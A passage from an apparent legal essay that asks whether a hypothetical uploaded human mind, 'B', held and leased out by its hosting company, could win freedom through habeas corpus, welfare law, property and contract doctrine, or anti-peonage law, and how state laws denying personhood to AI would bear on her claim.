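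B's position on release is mixed. Happy's lawyers conceded that the elephant could not walk the streets of New York, and a sanctuary would still have confined her. B is asking for liberty in the ordinary sense insofar as she wants to leave the company's control altogether and decide for herself where to run. If she disliked her new host, she could move again, which an elephant in a sanctuary cannot do.

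Release normally requires a custodian only to stop holding someone, which was enough for Somerset because he could walk out of the courtroom. If the company merely stopped running B, she would not be free, because she would not be conscious. A useful order would have to make the company hand her over in working condition, and another host would have to take her. Wilson pointed out that judges have long used habeas corpus to transfer children from one custodian to another, which would support such an order. However, B would be safer asking for a transfer to a host she had chosen than letting a judge place her as if she were a child.

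Whether courts must leave the question to legislatures depends largely on the state. In Colorado, the word "person" in the statute decided the case. In New York, even the majority accepted that judges define the writ's scope and that the legislature cannot cut it back, so the court chose to send Happy's lawyers to the legislature when it could have decided the question itself. Liebman urges courts not to do this. He studied the laws by which Idaho and Utah ruled out personhood for animals and artificial intelligence, and found that their sponsors relied on misinformation about what advocates wanted. Judges can reply that elected bodies are entitled to make poor decisions. But habeas corpus exists for people in custody, who often have little influence over elections, and B cannot vote.

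The fear of further claims is weaker for B in one way, though stronger in another. Freeing Happy might have raised doubts about dogs, pigs and laboratory mice, and the dissenting judges struggled to say where the line would fall. A ruling for B could be limited to minds copied from human brains, so it need not affect pet ownership, and no established industry depends on owning such minds.

Uploads pose a problem for courts that elephants do not, because software is easy to copy. Elephants are few and breed slowly, but a host could run a million instances of Ruth in an afternoon, each with the same claim as B. A court that freed one would have trouble refusing the rest, and somebody would have to pay for the computers they ran on. The company should not be able to defeat B's claim by creating more claimants, but a judge would be right to worry about what an order freeing B would require. This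 objection will also grow stronger if uploads become common before anyone brings a case, because many businesses will by then rely on them, so B would do better as one of the first claimants.

### Welfare law for uploads

Animals already have a good deal of legal protection without being legal persons. Welfare laws limit what owners may do to animals but don't end ownership. The U.S. Animal Welfare Act of 1966 sets minimum standards for animals in research, exhibition and transport. New York prohibits torturing, neglecting or unjustifiably killing an animal. It also lets people set up trusts to care for their pets and lets divorce courts consider a pet's best interests.

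These laws would not cover B. New York's cruelty law defines an animal as "every living creature except a human being". The definition would exclude B if she proved that she was human, and if she failed, the company could argue that a program is not a living creature. A legislature would have to write a new law, probably much like Muzyka's livestock option. The legislature could also limit isolation and working hours, and send inspectors to check how hosts treated their uploads.

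Such a law would be a useful first step. Legislators could pass it without agreeing on whether uploads are persons, much as Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act without agreeing on animal rights. It could also protect uploads whose emulations were too incomplete to win a personhood case. Inspection might be the most valuable part, because somebody outside the company would learn that B existed and could ask her what she wanted.

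In *Tilikum's Splash*, Mouzourakis concludes from the failure of the orcas' Thirteenth Amendment suit that animal advocates should, as a tactic, keep to welfare cases, where they can ask courts for much less. Wilson's dissent lends this approach some support, since he argued that welfare statutes already give animals rights, such as a dog's right not to be tortured. If he is right, a welfare law for uploads would give them rights, and later laws could add more.

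The opposing view is that welfare laws make ownership more secure. According to Mouzourakis, the legal scholar Gary Francione wants the law to stop treating animals as property, and objects that the welfare approach accepts killing animals or making them suffer as long as people do it humanely. A company could advertise that it met every government standard for uploads, and the public might feel the problem had been solved.

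The elephant cases are this side's best evidence, because in both, laws meant to protect animals helped their owner defend keeping them. DiFiore cited New York's animal welfare statutes as a reason to refuse Happy's petition, reasoning that a ruling for Happy would displace a system the legislature had carefully designed. The Colorado trial judge held that even if the elephants could bring a case, their confinement was lawful, since the law permits zoos to keep animals for display and nobody had shown that this zoo was breaking the rules.

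Somerset's case shows why a law regulating the treatment of uploads could be dangerous for B. Mansfield freed Somerset because no positive law supported what Stewart had done. The company can now rely only on general property and contract law, which doesn't mention holding a person. A statute that set how many hours an upload could work, and when a host could delete one, would come much closer to authorising hosts to hold her.

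The history of slavery can support either side. In 1823 the British Parliament considered a motion for gradual abolition and chose to improve slaves' conditions instead. The government's 1824 order for Trinidad banned the flogging of women, allowed slaves to buy their freedom, and appointed a Protector to hear their complaints. Protectors sent reports to London, where abolitionists used them as evidence. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833. The reforms may have hastened that vote by exposing how owners behaved, or given Parliament an excuse to wait ten years.

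Welfare law, like guardianship, also fails to give effect to B's own wishes, even though she can say what they are. If she told an inspector that she wanted to leave, a pure welfare law would require the inspector to send her back to work. Such a law would still be better than no protection at all, but only if it said expressly that it gave hosts no right to own or hold an upload, and let uploads take their own claims to court.

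## State laws that deny personhood to software

A welfare law would at least leave open whether B is a person, but four American states have passed laws that may rule that out. These exclusion laws declare that artificial intelligence cannot be a legal person, and most also exclude animals and parts of nature. Their sponsors were thinking about chatbots, apes and trees, and none seems to have considered a copied human mind.

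### The four laws

In 2022, Idaho became the first state to pass a law denying personhood to artificial intelligence. Liebman reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels staffed by robots. Under the law, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Corporations and other entities that Idaho already recognised keep their status.

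It is doubtful whether this covers B. In ordinary use, artificial intelligence means a machine that engineers have built to do things that take intelligence. Engineers built B's software, but they copied the intelligence from Ruth. B could also rely on the word "granted". Natural persons have their status without anyone granting it, so she could say that she is asking the court to recognise a person who already exists, though a judge might find that argument too clever.

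Utah's law rules out that second argument. Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and weather. The last item is "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", where taxonomic domains are biologists' broadest groupings of living things. That item does not cover B, who either is a human being or belongs to no such group. The company would have to rely on "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate object". The sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a Senate committee that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". If a court took that as the law's purpose, B would again have to show that an upload is human, so her position in Utah is also in doubt.

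The North Dakota bill of 2023 began as a ban so broad that it would have denied personhood to corporations. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. The definition covers individuals, organisations and government bodies, and excludes artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. B could argue that she is an individual, and the company could argue that she is artificial intelligence, so her status under this definition is also unclear.

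Tennessee's law is the only one of the four that clearly seems to cover B. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* records that the House approved the measure by 93 votes to 2 and that it became law in April 2026. The definition of "person" in Tennessee's statutes now excludes artificial intelligence and "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". B runs as a software program. She could argue that she is more than the program she runs on, as a human being is more than a brain, but few judges would read such a plain list that way.

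According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Tennessee bill originally also defined "human being", "life" and "natural person", tying them to living members of *Homo sapiens*. An amendment removed those definitions, so B could still try to rely on a Tennessee statute that protects a "human being" or a "natural person" without using the word "person" on its own.

### What a state can and cannot decide

These laws apply to matters of state law, including most of what B would need from day to day, such as contracts, wages, property and guardians. Tennessee's habeas corpus statute, for example, offers the writ to "any person" being held. The new definition of "person" would probably defeat B's petition there, much as the Colorado elephants' petition failed because they were not persons.

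North Dakota and Tennessee only define the word "person" as used in their statutes, so a court in either state could in principle still recognise B under judge-made law or the state constitution. The Idaho and Utah laws are broader because they forbid personhood on any legal basis. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that the legislature violated the separation of powers by forbidding judges to recognise personhood. The case was pending when Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* appeared in The Regulatory Review in 2026.

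State judges must follow the federal Constitution even when a state statute conflicts with it, so if the Thirteenth Amendment protects uploads, it protects them in Tennessee. Federal courts would also decide for themselves who counts as a person under the federal forced labour statute. But B would first have to persuade a court that she is a person, and the company would cite the exclusion laws as evidence of how Americans now use the word. Until she won, the company could move her to a server in whichever state suited it best.

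A law can deny that B is a person without giving anyone a right to hold her. None of the four enacted laws gives anyone that right, so none supplies the positive law that was missing in Somerset's case.

### Ohio's bill and the other proposals

A bill in Ohio comes much closer to authorising the company to hold B. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computation. B almost certainly meets this definition. Her lawyers might use brain researchers' distinction between simulation and emulation to argue that she has cognitive functions rather than simulating them, but the definition requires only that she be capable of simulating them, which any human mind can do by acting a role.

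The bill would then declare her "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law and bar anyone from considering her conscious or self-aware. Even perfect records of Ruth's scan could not prove otherwise in a dispute under state law. She could not own anything, marry or manage a company, which would block the plan to escape through an LLC. Anything she earned would belong to whoever was responsible for running her.

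The bill defines an AI system's owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" it. Owners must keep "proper oversight and control measures" over systems that could affect people's welfare or property. The drafters wanted to stop companies from neglecting dangerous software. Applied to B, the bill would make the host her owner and require it to keep controlling her, whereas Stewart had no such statute to cite before Lord Mansfield.

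Ohio's H.B. 469 looks hurriedly drafted. It defines "emergent properties" and then never uses the term, as Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the state's legislators.

Rost counts at least nine states whose legislatures have considered or passed measures of this kind. The newest is a proposal in Kentucky. Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, announced it in September, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that the Oklahoma bill reached a Senate committee.

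| State | Proposal | Last recorded step | Does it cover B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from personhood, marriage, property and company office | Introduced in September 2025; lapses when the session ends on 31 December 2026 unless it passes | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Bars personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; a Senate committee approved it in April | In doubt |
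| Washington, South Carolina, Missouri | Copy Utah's list of eleven categories | Introduced | In doubt, as in Utah |
| Missouri (separate bill) | Declares AI systems "non-sentient entities" | Introduced | In doubt |
| Kentucky | AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026; the legislature next meets in January 2027 | In doubt |

None of these appears to have become law. In a paper published on 2 December 2026, Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre still counted "at least four" states with a ban, which matches the four enacted laws.

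### Why legislators want these laws

The most common reason for these laws is liability. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". According to *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026), Camuel wants to keep criminals from escaping responsibility by having software carry out the crime. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) shares Chesterman's worry that an AI person with no assets could take the blame for its makers, and adds that courts seldom pierce the corporate veil.

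Companies have given legislators some reason to worry. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Schneier (2026) describes how Character.AI tried to end a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of talking to its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not apply because it sold a service. The judge accepted neither argument. But neither argument required the chatbot to be a person, so a law denying personhood to software would not have affected the defence.

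Exclusion laws also do little about companies run by software, because the company itself is an ordinary legal person, as Markovic (2026) notes in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. California's approach looks better suited to this problem. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the system acted on its own. The same rule would keep B's host liable for her work without settling her legal status.

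Other sponsors fear confusion about who can marry, own property or hold office. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office in Wyoming and abroad. In Washington, the sponsor was mostly responding to a local vote that gave a river legal rights, and the bill covered AI because it adopted Utah's list. Where a statute's text is unclear, B could use this history to argue that legislators were solving other problems.

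Of the reasons for these laws, religious belief is the hardest to address with a better liability rule. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the Ohio bill's sponsor answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made human beings in his image. Nichols told Kalantry that natural rights are "rooted in human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) likewise traces the American tradition of natural rights to beliefs about humans as created beings.

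People who hold this view would accept that Ruth bore God's image, but could reasonably disagree about whether a copy does. Kalantry thinks the Idaho and Utah sponsors were really applying a genetic test, since both states also have laws that treat embryos as people. That reading may fit Brooks better than Nichols, whose explanation doesn't mention genes. A genetic test would be the worst one for B. An embryo would pass it, but she would fail because she has no genome, even though she remembers a whole human life.

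### Hoel and Aguirre's argument

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make the most developed recent case against AI personhood in *The Rights Monster*, without relying on religion or genes. Hoel is a neuroscientist at Bicameral Labs, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology. They argue that an entity deserves the personhood humans have only if it is a single conscious subject that lasts over time and can feel happiness and pain, and they do not think current AI meets that standard. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) adds that it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because a system runs on silicon. Tennessee's definition comes close to ruling it out on that basis.

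They also argue that the artificial neural networks now in use are unlikely to be conscious because of how those networks are built. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) gives one version of this argument. A scientific theory of consciousness must be testable and non-trivial. Language models are close to other systems that would give the same outputs for the same inputs, and no testable, non-trivial theory could count those other systems as conscious. Theories that tie consciousness to continual learning avoid this problem, but they count against language models, which do not keep learning from experience as people do.

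A faithful upload would go on learning, because Ruth's brain did. The argument is therefore much weaker against B, though it would still apply to a model like Eon's fly, whose connections never change. The argument is also dangerous, because the company hosting B could freeze her learning to make her a more predictable worker and then claim that she had stopped being conscious. Patients with severe amnesia can still learn in some ways, but they form almost no lasting memories of events and are plainly conscious, so a court should be slow to accept the company's claim.

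Hoel and Aguirre also doubt that an AI system contains one enduring subject, especially now that systems often work as swarms. B's case is stronger, since she remembers one life and continues from the end of it. If the company let her run undisturbed, she would be as much a single subject as Ruth was. Copying, resetting and merging could undermine that, but the host does these things to her, and it would be perverse to let them defeat her claim.

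Hoel and Aguirre's argument about control applies to uploads almost unchanged. Hoel writes that rights are for "freedom from control", and software with votes could outnumber human voters by copying itself. A host could edit Ruth's politics and then run a million instances of her before an election. This is a good reason not to give every instance a vote, but a much weaker reason to let anyone own her. Hoel and Aguirre themselves divide rights into powers, such as voting and holding property, and protections, such as the one against torture, and freedom from slavery is one of the protections.

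They would answer that almost any right leads to demands for more, because an AI system can argue for itself. B probably would demand more. So did people freed from slavery, and nobody now thinks that justified keeping them enslaved. Unlike freed people, B could multiply overnight, so a legislature might protect B from ownership while limiting how many instances anyone could create.

Some people worry about control because they want to be able to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law could treat an AI system as a natural person and still require an off-switch. They rely on fair procedure and the ordinary rules for balancing one person's rights against another's. They argue that suspending a system while storing its full state would be lawful in nearly every case that matters for safety, provided the suspension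 was regularly reviewed, but that permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. This argument would help B's host little, because the host pauses her for its own convenience and nobody reviews the decision.

Two of Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations fit uploads badly. They want AI systems to remain under the control of natural persons, which for B could mean a legal duty to have a master. They also recommend designing AI to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying it personhood does no wrong. That might work for a chatbot, but if Ruth's consciousness depended on how her brain worked, a copy without that capacity would not be faithful to her, so the equivalent precaution would be not to make uploads.

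### The critics' reply

Rost objects that legislators are declaring an answer to an unsettled scientific question and leaving no way to reopen it. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws or bills he reviewed expires after a set time, requires scientific review or distinguishes today's systems from later ones.

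The first half of this objection fits the Ohio bill and one of the Missouri bills, which make declarations about sentience. It fits the enacted laws less well, because they deny AI a legal status without declaring whether it has feelings. A legislature may have practical reasons to refuse personhood even to a conscious being, as New York's judges did with Happy. Under Tennessee's statute, proof that B was conscious would be irrelevant to whether she was a "person".

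Rost also goes too far in calling the laws permanent, because any later legislature can repeal them. He argues more convincingly that nothing obliges legislators to reconsider them, and that the beings with the most reason to ask for a review would have no vote. He proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that they be reviewed if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Britain has a standing committee to advise Parliament on animal sentience as the evidence develops.

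An expiry date would suit B better than a trigger, because a panel watching for consciousness in language models might find nothing new in the year someone first ran a human emulation. Ten years is also a long wait for someone the company can delete at any time.

### An exemption for emulated humans

Legislators could avoid the delay by exempting uploads before any exist. A clause might read:

> This section does not apply to a program made by scanning a particular human being's brain and built to reproduce how that brain worked. A court may decide whether such a program is a person. Until a court decides, nothing in this section gives anyone a right to own, hold or erase the program, and whoever controls its computers is liable for any harm it causes.

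The opening sentence defines an upload by its origin and mechanism. A test of conversation or ability would also cover chatbots trained on a dead person's messages, and companies would have an incentive to pass off ordinary products as emulated humans. The words "built to reproduce" are deliberately loose because the first uploads will be incomplete. A numerical threshold, such as the 90 per cent of neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole brain", would be easier to apply, but a host could delete neurons until its upload no longer met the threshold. The company cannot change B's origin, although it can hide the records.

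The clause should be easier to pass because it does not declare that B is a person. Sponsors worried about liability would lose nothing, since the host stays responsible while her status is uncertain. The clause mentions owning and holding because of Somerset, so that no company could treat the exemption itself as permission to own or hold her.

Where the clause goes also matters. In Tennessee it would have to qualify the definition of "person", and in Utah it would have to apply to both artificial intelligence and inanimate objects. In Ohio it would have to cover the whole chapter, or B might escape the ban on personhood but still be nonsentient by law, with an owner who has a duty to control her. People who have signed up for brain preservation can vote, unlike B, and are the most likely to ask for such a clause.

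## Who would own the scan, the software and the servers

An exemption for uploads would stop one kind of statute from counting against B, but the company would keep whatever rights ordinary property law gives it. Its lawyers would probably avoid claiming to own a person and instead claim a brain, a data file, a program, some computers and the finished reports. The law treats each of these items differently. Ruth's heirs also have claims, which could be as dangerous to B as the company's, because heirs who won the software would become B's new owners.

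### The preserved brain

The brain may belong to nobody. In Anglo-American law, no one owns a dead body, although relatives have a temporary "quasi-property" right to bury it (Rose 2019, *Cold Corpses, Hot News, and Dead IP*). According to Rogers in the Hastings Law Journal, American judges broke with hundreds of years of English common law to create this right. Rogers cites Nectome's plans as a reason to worry about the ambiguous status of the dead.

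The right to bury a relative does little to help a family recover the brain. Hay & Kilner's *Who owns my body following my death?* describes a 1996 English case, Dobson v North Tyneside Health Authority. A hospital had removed a young woman's brain for a post-mortem, stored it in paraffin wax and later disposed of it, and the judges held that her family had no right to possess it. In Shipley v. City of New York (2015), a medical examiner kept a teenager's brain after an autopsy without telling his parents, who found out after his schoolmates saw the labelled jar on a trip to the mortuary. New York's highest court held that returning the body was enough. Burton notes in the William & Mary Law Review that American courts have generally been unreceptive to tort claims over human remains.

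The company would say that Ruth gave it her brain. American states let people donate their bodies for transplant, therapy, research or education, and they generally put the recipient's rights ahead of the family's. In one case, a man had signed up to be frozen by the cryonics organisation Alcor, but his siblings buried him. In 2010 an Iowa appeals court ordered them to let Alcor dig him up. Ruth's heirs might argue that mapping her brain was research but that leasing out workers made from the map was not. The scanning would already have destroyed the brain, so they could hope for money at most.

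*Dead Bodies as Quasi-Persons* (2024) shows that criminal law, tort law, licensing and even zoning rules protect the dignity of corpses, and it calls corpses quasi-persons for that reason. Someone who mutilated Ruth's body could go to prison, but none of these laws protect B, so the company can edit B as it likes.

### The scan and John Moore's cells

The closest precedent for the scan is *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), a Supreme Court of California case about a patient's spleen. John Moore alleged that his doctor, David Golde, had recommended removing the organ to treat his leukaemia while secretly planning to do research on it. For the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles so that Golde could take more blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde grew a self-sustaining cell line from the samples, and the university patented it. A biotechnology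 firm gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

Moore sued for conversion, the wrong of interfering with someone else's property, but the judges refused to extend it to his cells. No earlier case supported his claim to own them after they left his body, and a state statute on medical waste left him few of an owner's usual powers over them. He could not own the patented cell line either, because it was "factually and legally distinct" from the cells. The judges also feared for innocent researchers, because conversion does not depend on fault and anyone who later received a sample could be liable without knowing that Moore had never agreed.

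Moore could still sue Golde for hiding his financial interest, because a doctor must disclose any financial interest that might affect his medical judgment. The university and the companies were not Moore's doctors and had no such duty of their own. Ruth's heirs might have a similar claim if her doctor was taking money from the company, but probably not if the company merely kept quiet about its plans to lease her out.

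The company would argue that an emulation differs from a brain even more than a cell line differs from a spleen. That is true, but part of the reasoning in Moore works against the company. Moore compared his cells to a face or a name, which the law lets people control. The judges answered that the useful genetic material was the same in everybody, "no more unique to Moore than the number of vertebrae in the spine". But the scan is valuable to someone who wants an upload because it records what was unique to Ruth. A court could also see less reason to protect a leasing business than medical research.

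Even a complete victory on this point would give the scan to Ruth's estate. It would not give B to herself.

Without Moore, the company's claim would rest mainly on secrecy. A scan is a collection of facts about a brain, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that the effort of gathering facts does not create a copyright. Trade secret law fits better, since it protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. If B copied herself to another host, the company could accuse her and the new host of stealing its secret. Federal law does protect an individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected crime. B would need that protection even to show her own lawyer how her mind was built, and she would have it only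 if the law counted her as an "individual".

### Neural-data laws

Privacy law focuses on the person the data describes, so it should suit B better. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counted five US states with laws on neural data, and Delaware's governor signed a sixth in September.

Most of these laws were a response to headsets that read brain signals. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four. California's law covers information "generated by measuring the activity" of a consumer's nervous system, and Connecticut's uses nearly the same words but covers only the central nervous system. A dead brain has no activity to measure, and an electron microscope photographing slices of it records only structure, so the scan probably falls outside both laws.

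Montana's definition adds data "associated with neural activity", which might cover more, but the law's duties seem to apply only to businesses that handle genetic data. Colorado's wider category of biological data includes the nervous system's "properties" and "compositions", but only when someone uses them for identification, so the law might not apply to a company that never tried to prove who B was.

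Once B is running, the company has a record of her neurons firing. That record would count as neural data if a court accepted that a simulated nervous system is a nervous system and that B is a consumer. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) announced that from 1 January 2027 companies will need opt-in consent to process neural data. The company cannot run B without processing her neural data, so in Delaware she might be able to refuse to be run, but only after persuading a court that she is a person.

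Vermont's law best describes an uploaded person's situation. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises each individual's right to protection from "unauthorized neurotechnological alterations in mental functions critical to personality". The act defines none of these words and sets no penalty. A state advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to recommend definitions, and it could easily mention people whose nervous systems are software.

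The broadest definition of neural data comes from UNESCO, whose member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions, neural data reveals the "structure, activity and function" of the nervous system, a definition that would include the scan. Under the recommendation, neurotechnology at work should be strictly voluntary, and workers should be able to opt out at any time. But the recommendation is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* (2025).

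Chile went further by amending its constitution, which since 2021 has required special protection for brain activity and "the information derived from it". Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* recounts how a former senator, Guido Girardi, used this provision against Emotiv, an American company that had stored recordings from his headset. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete all data from his use of it. A bill with detailed rules was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

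Girardi wanted his data deleted, but if Ruth's heirs won the same order, it would kill B. Privacy law is written for people who exist apart from their data and are unharmed when it is deleted. Many privacy statutes also let people demand a portable copy of their data, which would suit B much better. A neural-data law written with uploads in mind should give a running upload the right to a copy and prevent anyone else from obtaining an order to delete her.

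### The software and the servers

The emulation software has two parts. The first is the engine, which programmers wrote and which would run anybody's brain. The company owns the copyright in it, as it would in a word processor. The second is the model of Ruth, a very large table of connections and settings that makes the engine behave like her and nobody else.

It is doubtful whether anyone owns a copyright in the table. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The D.C. Circuit held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Ruth was human, but she did not write her synapses, and machines traced most of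 them. The employees who corrected errors and chose the missing settings might have a copyright in those choices, so an upload built largely on guesswork would be easier to own than a faithful one.

Patents leave a similar gap. The company could patent its scanning methods, as the university patented Moore's cell line. Since 2011 a federal statute has barred patents on a "human organism", but it might not protect B, because an upload may not count as an organism. Still, a patent on B herself would require a human invention, and the company only copied her accurately.

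The company bought the servers and owns them, and neither Ruth's estate nor B has any claim to them. Owning a computer does not make the company the owner of everything stored on it, just as a cloud company does not own its customers' accounts. But it does let the company deny access to the servers and shut them down. Although the company has only weak legal title to the part of B that came from Ruth, the servers and trade secrecy give it nearly complete practical control over that part.

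### The work

B writes reports for a client. If B is a machine, Thaler's case suggests that her reports have no author and therefore no copyright. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court's reasons included that machines cannot own property and have no lifespan by which to measure a copyright's duration. Without copyright, the client's competitors could copy B's reports, though contracts and confidentiality would protect most office work.

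This gives the company a reason to call B human when it wants a copyright and a machine when she wants to leave. Her lawyers should look for any copyright registration form that names a human author, since the company would have to explain whether that form or its claim that she is a machine was true.

In *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, a 2021 analysis in JURIST, João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin foresaw a worse result. They discuss the television comedy *Upload*, in which the company Horizen runs dead people in a virtual afterlife and owns everything they create. As a real parallel, they cite a Shenzhen court that gave the Chinese company Tencent the rights to articles written by its Dreamwriter program. Under present American law, Horizen would more likely get no copyright, but the uploads couldn't own one either.

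If B is a person, she is the first owner of the copyright in her reports unless she is an employee or has signed a suitable agreement. An employer can own its employees' work, but it has to pay them. A federal court that convicts someone of forced labour must also order restitution of at least what the labour was worth to the offender or what minimum wage and overtime laws would have guaranteed, whichever is greater. B could use the company's invoices to prove the amount.

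Ruth's heirs have no good claim to work done after she died. They inherit her copyrights, which last for 70 years after her death. If Ruth kept a diary and B wrote it out from memory, the heirs could stop B from publishing it.

### What Ruth's death does

A dead person cannot own anything. Ruth's house, savings, copyrights and contract claims pass into her estate, which pays her debts and distributes what is left. If the company had promised Ruth never to lease out an instance, her heirs could sue it for breaking the promise, or accept a payment and let the leases continue.

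Rights that protect Ruth's feelings mostly end when she dies. The European Union's main data-protection law does not apply to the dead, although member states may add their own rules. A California law meant for film stars lets heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's name, voice and likeness for 70 years, but only if these had commercial value when the person died or gained it because of the death. Ruth was not a film star, so the law may not cover her.

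B therefore starts with no money, no property and no standing to enforce the contract that produced her. Ruth could have improved B's position by requiring the company to promise, in that contract, to treat any future instance in certain ways. Contract law lets an outsider sue on a promise made for their benefit, even if the parties could not yet identify who that would be. B would still have to be a legal person to sue, but if she were, the court would have terms to enforce.

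People planning to be frozen have faced a similar problem. *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (Anissimov, 2008) describes a proposal by one speaker, Lori Rhodes, for two kinds of death certificate, one for irreversible and one for reversible cessation of life, followed by a certificate of revival. This would help a frozen patient more than it would help B, because it would be hard to call Ruth's death reversible after a machine had sliced her brain. B would need an official to accept that a person can return without her body.

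### Could Ruth's contract bind B?

In *Upload*, the dying hero has to accept Horizen's terms of service on a hospital trolley, giving up legal personhood, the right to own property and the ability to make contracts. Marinotti and Lubin argue that California courts would uphold such terms. Someone who challenges a standard-form contract there because of unequal bargaining power must also show that its terms are "substantively unconscionable", meaning overly harsh or one-sided. A court that did not regard uploads as persons would not recognise harsh treatment of them.

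This seems too pessimistic about the contract. California judges ask whether a term was unconscionable when the parties made it, and the customer then was Ruth, a living woman who expected to wake up on the company's servers. A term that let the company own her labour forever and erase her at will was extremely harsh for her, and with only days to live she was in a very weak position to negotiate. The company should not be able to defend the term by pointing to the loss of status that the term was supposed to cause.

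A contract cannot take away personhood. People can sign away their house or their right to sue over a particular accident, but the law determines who is a legal person, and signing a statement that one is not a person does not change one's status. The uploads in the series lack rights because the law does not recognize them, and Horizen's terms only make it look as though they agreed to this.

The rule against contracting into slavery is stronger than unconscionability, because it would apply even if Ruth had taken a year to decide, consulted three lawyers and received a generous price. A federal statute of 1867 voids any attempt to make people work off a debt as peons, whether the service is "voluntary or involuntary".

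The company can rely on the worst terms of the contract only if B is legally a thing. If B is Ruth, she signed the contract, but a contract cannot make her a slave. If B is a new person, she never signed, and Ruth had no more power to sell B's labour than a mother has to sell her adult daughter's. A fair term, such as a reasonable price for hosting, might still bind B if she is Ruth.

Marinotti and Lubin may still be right about what would happen to B. Striking out the contract would remove only one of the company's defences. The company would then argue that it had never relied on her consent, because she is a program and a program's consent isn't needed.

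### The hosting bill

Suppose B won the right to wages, and the company won the right to charge her for computing. She would look much more like a free worker, but the company could take back her wages through those charges.

In this example, with invented figures, B starts with a debt of $60,000 for preserving and scanning Ruth's brain, at one per cent interest a month. B runs 24 hours a day and works 14 hours a day, seven days a week. The company credits her with $10 an hour for work it sells to the client for $25. It charges her $7 for each hour she runs, though running her costs it only $2. The last column shows the same month if B received the full $25 an hour for her work and paid only the $2 an hour it costs to run her.

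| First month (30 days) | Company's terms | Full price, actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 420 hours of work | $4,200 | $10,500 |
| Charge for 720 hours of running | $5,040 | $1,440 |
| Interest | $600 | $600 |
| Change in B's debt | Up $1,440 | Down $8,460 |

Under the company's terms, B would owe about $78,300 after one year and $177,600 after five years. Under the terms in the last column, she would be free of debt in the seventh month.

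Unlike a human worker, B pays $7 for every hour in which she reads, talks to a friend or does nothing. To keep her debt from growing, she would have to work almost 19 hours a day. If she instead let the company switch her off whenever she wasn't working, her bill would fall to $2,940 and she would clear the debt in about five and a half years, but she would experience that time as uninterrupted work.

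The example meets the treaty definition of debt bondage, since the reasonable value of B's work does not go towards her debt. American law calls the practice peonage, which the Supreme Court defined in 1905 as compulsory service based on a debt to the master. Both the compulsion and the debt are necessary, so an employee who borrows from her boss is not a peon if she can quit and leave the boss to sue for the money.

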